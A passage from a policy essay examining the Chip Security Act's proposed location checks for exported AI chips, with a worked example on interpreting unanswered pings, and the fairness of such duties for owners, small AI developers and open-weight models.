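The Chip Security Act would require exporters to have a way of checking that their chips haven't been diverted. A House committee approved it on 26 March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding it to the annual defence bill, according to Political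 Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal says that was the last approval needed to include it. The act is not yet law, and its wording could still change.

The best-known method is a ping. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, which the chip signs and sends back. The server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a landmark in Singapore can't be in mainland China.

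| Result of the ping | What it shows | What it doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| A quick, valid reply | Something holding the chip's key is near the landmark | Whether someone has copied the key, or who is using the chip |
| A slow, valid reply | The key is still in use and online | Whether distance or a congested network caused the delay |
| No reply | No valid answer reached the server | Whether the chip is off, broken, disconnected or smuggled |
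| A quick reply to a landmark near a banned destination | The chip is probably not where it should be | Who moved it, and whether they had permission |

Only the last result is positive evidence that someone has moved the chip. An unanswered ping has many of the same innocent causes as an unanswered IFF challenge. A data centre may keep spare chips in storage, or its firewall may block the landmark server after an update.

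Suppose companies have exported 100,000 chips and smugglers have diverted 1,000 of them. In one week, 950 of the smuggled chips and 4,950 (5 percent) of the other 99,000 don't answer, so the chance that a silent chip has been smuggled is about 16 percent. Now suppose owners get a month to fix the problem, and nine in ten of the silent legitimate chips start answering. That leaves 495 legitimate chips and the same 950 smuggled ones silent, so the chance rises to about 66 percent. The delay is fairer to honest owners and makes the remaining silence much better evidence of smuggling, but it also gives smugglers a month to move the chips.

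*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, takes roughly this approach. It lets the Commerce Department require a report whenever a check fails "to confirm" that nobody has diverted a chip, but only after allowing reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The committee's March version made the report mandatory, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

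Requiring a report whenever confirmation is missing puts the burden of proof on the exporter. It would be alarming if a missile crew worked this way, but a report only alerts an official that a chip needs to be found. The harm to an honest owner is modest as long as officials treat the report as a reason to inquire.

Supporters of the bill mostly want the same response. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends using pings and following up leads with physical inspections. It concludes that the system would be affordable and would raise smugglers' costs, but has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, sensibly points out that if inspections happen at predictable times, a smuggler can move the evidence beforehand.

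Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has very limited resources, so the number of leads matters. In the invented example, inspectors would have 5,900 silent chips to look for without the repair period and 1,445 with it.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, a think tank that supports verification, suggests that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down chips in restricted places. Shutting down every silent chip would be far harsher than requiring a report. In the first week of the example, it would disable 4,950 chips belonging to honest owners, if the shutdown command reached them, and might stop a hospital's AI system because of a firewall setting.

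*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Huizenga's text doesn't go that far. It says only that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, which doesn't forbid the department from requiring one.

Whether pings would work on a large scale is disputed. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), its representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that Nvidia could do the tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing. The claim of infeasibility is harder to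 believe now that Nvidia, as Faisal reports, has announced that it will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia's tracking software.

### Who bears the cost

The case for compulsion is strongest when a check becomes useful only after nearly everyone adopts it. An agent's maker gains little by signing while websites have to accept unsigned agents, and websites have to accept them because so few makers sign. A law or a dominant company can break this deadlock by requiring signatures. Once identification is compulsory, an authority can also penalise a failure to answer before anyone has done harm.

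But the people who comply are mostly those who were never a threat. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that chip tracking would burden responsible companies with unproven systems and false alarms while smugglers kept smuggling. This is partly right. Smugglers won't volunteer their location, but if honest owners' chips usually answer, the smuggled ones become easier to pick out. The objection is much stronger when honest owners often fail the check.

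Fixed costs hurt small developers most. A breach of California's law carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts separately, so a month's delay in adding a marker could cost $150,000. Google could easily pay that, but it would ruin two people running an image generator. The million-user threshold currently protects small developers. A bill to remove it, SB 1000, passed the state Senate by 33 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), and was still pending in late August. The bill would extend the law to many more people but drop the duty to offer a visible label, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026).

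Open-weight models are harder to fit into these laws. Anyone who downloads an image model can delete the code that adds the marker, and the developer can't take back the copy. California prohibits hosting websites from distributing systems that don't comply, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*. A website with thousands of models may find it cheaper to remove the obscure ones than to test them all. The developers of those models would then lose their audience even if nobody had used the models to deceive anyone, and copies already on people's computers would keep producing unmarked images.

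The privacy risk depends on what the answer must contain. California's detection tools report "system provenance data", which describes the AI system that made an image but not the user. A marker that named the user would endanger a dissident who makes satirical videos. Huizenga's text lets the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. That is reasonable for a data centre full of restricted hardware. It would be intrusive for a gaming PC, but the text excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

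### What would make a duty fair

Honest parties need a cheap way to comply before anyone penalises their silence. Free certificates gave websites a cheap way to adopt encryption. The chip bill allows inspections or sworn inventories in place of pings, which helps companies whose chips can't connect to an outside server, though an inspection costs far more than a ping. For AI agents, a fair scheme would offer free signing keys from several issuers, so that no single company could decide who takes part.

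Some parties should be exempt even when identification is compulsory, as gliders are from most transponder rules. Each exemption means that more parties are silent for legitimate reasons, which makes silence weaker evidence against everyone else. The rule-maker can limit this effect by making exemptions easy to check, for example through a public register of small AI models. Anyone who traced an unmarked image to a registered model would then know that it broke no rule.

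A grace period should give owners time to prepare before the duty starts and time to repair a fault after a failed check. Chrome, for example, gave site owners advance notice through more than a year of partial warnings. Lawmakers are more likely to forget the repair period, which suits a chip that has stopped responding better than an agent trying to move money immediately.

Appeals are the weakest part of the schemes described here. A website owner could remove Chrome's label without help, so an appeal hardly mattered, but an exporter or data centre wrongly suspected of smuggling can't clear its name alone. Huizenga's text sets out no appeal against a report, and it applies a section of export law that exempts most of the department's decisions from ordinary judicial review. Civil penalties still require a hearing, but an owner could lose customers or export licences long before it takes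 place. A fair law would let the owner see what the check found, offer other evidence such as a dated inspection, and get a decision from someone who didn't run the check.
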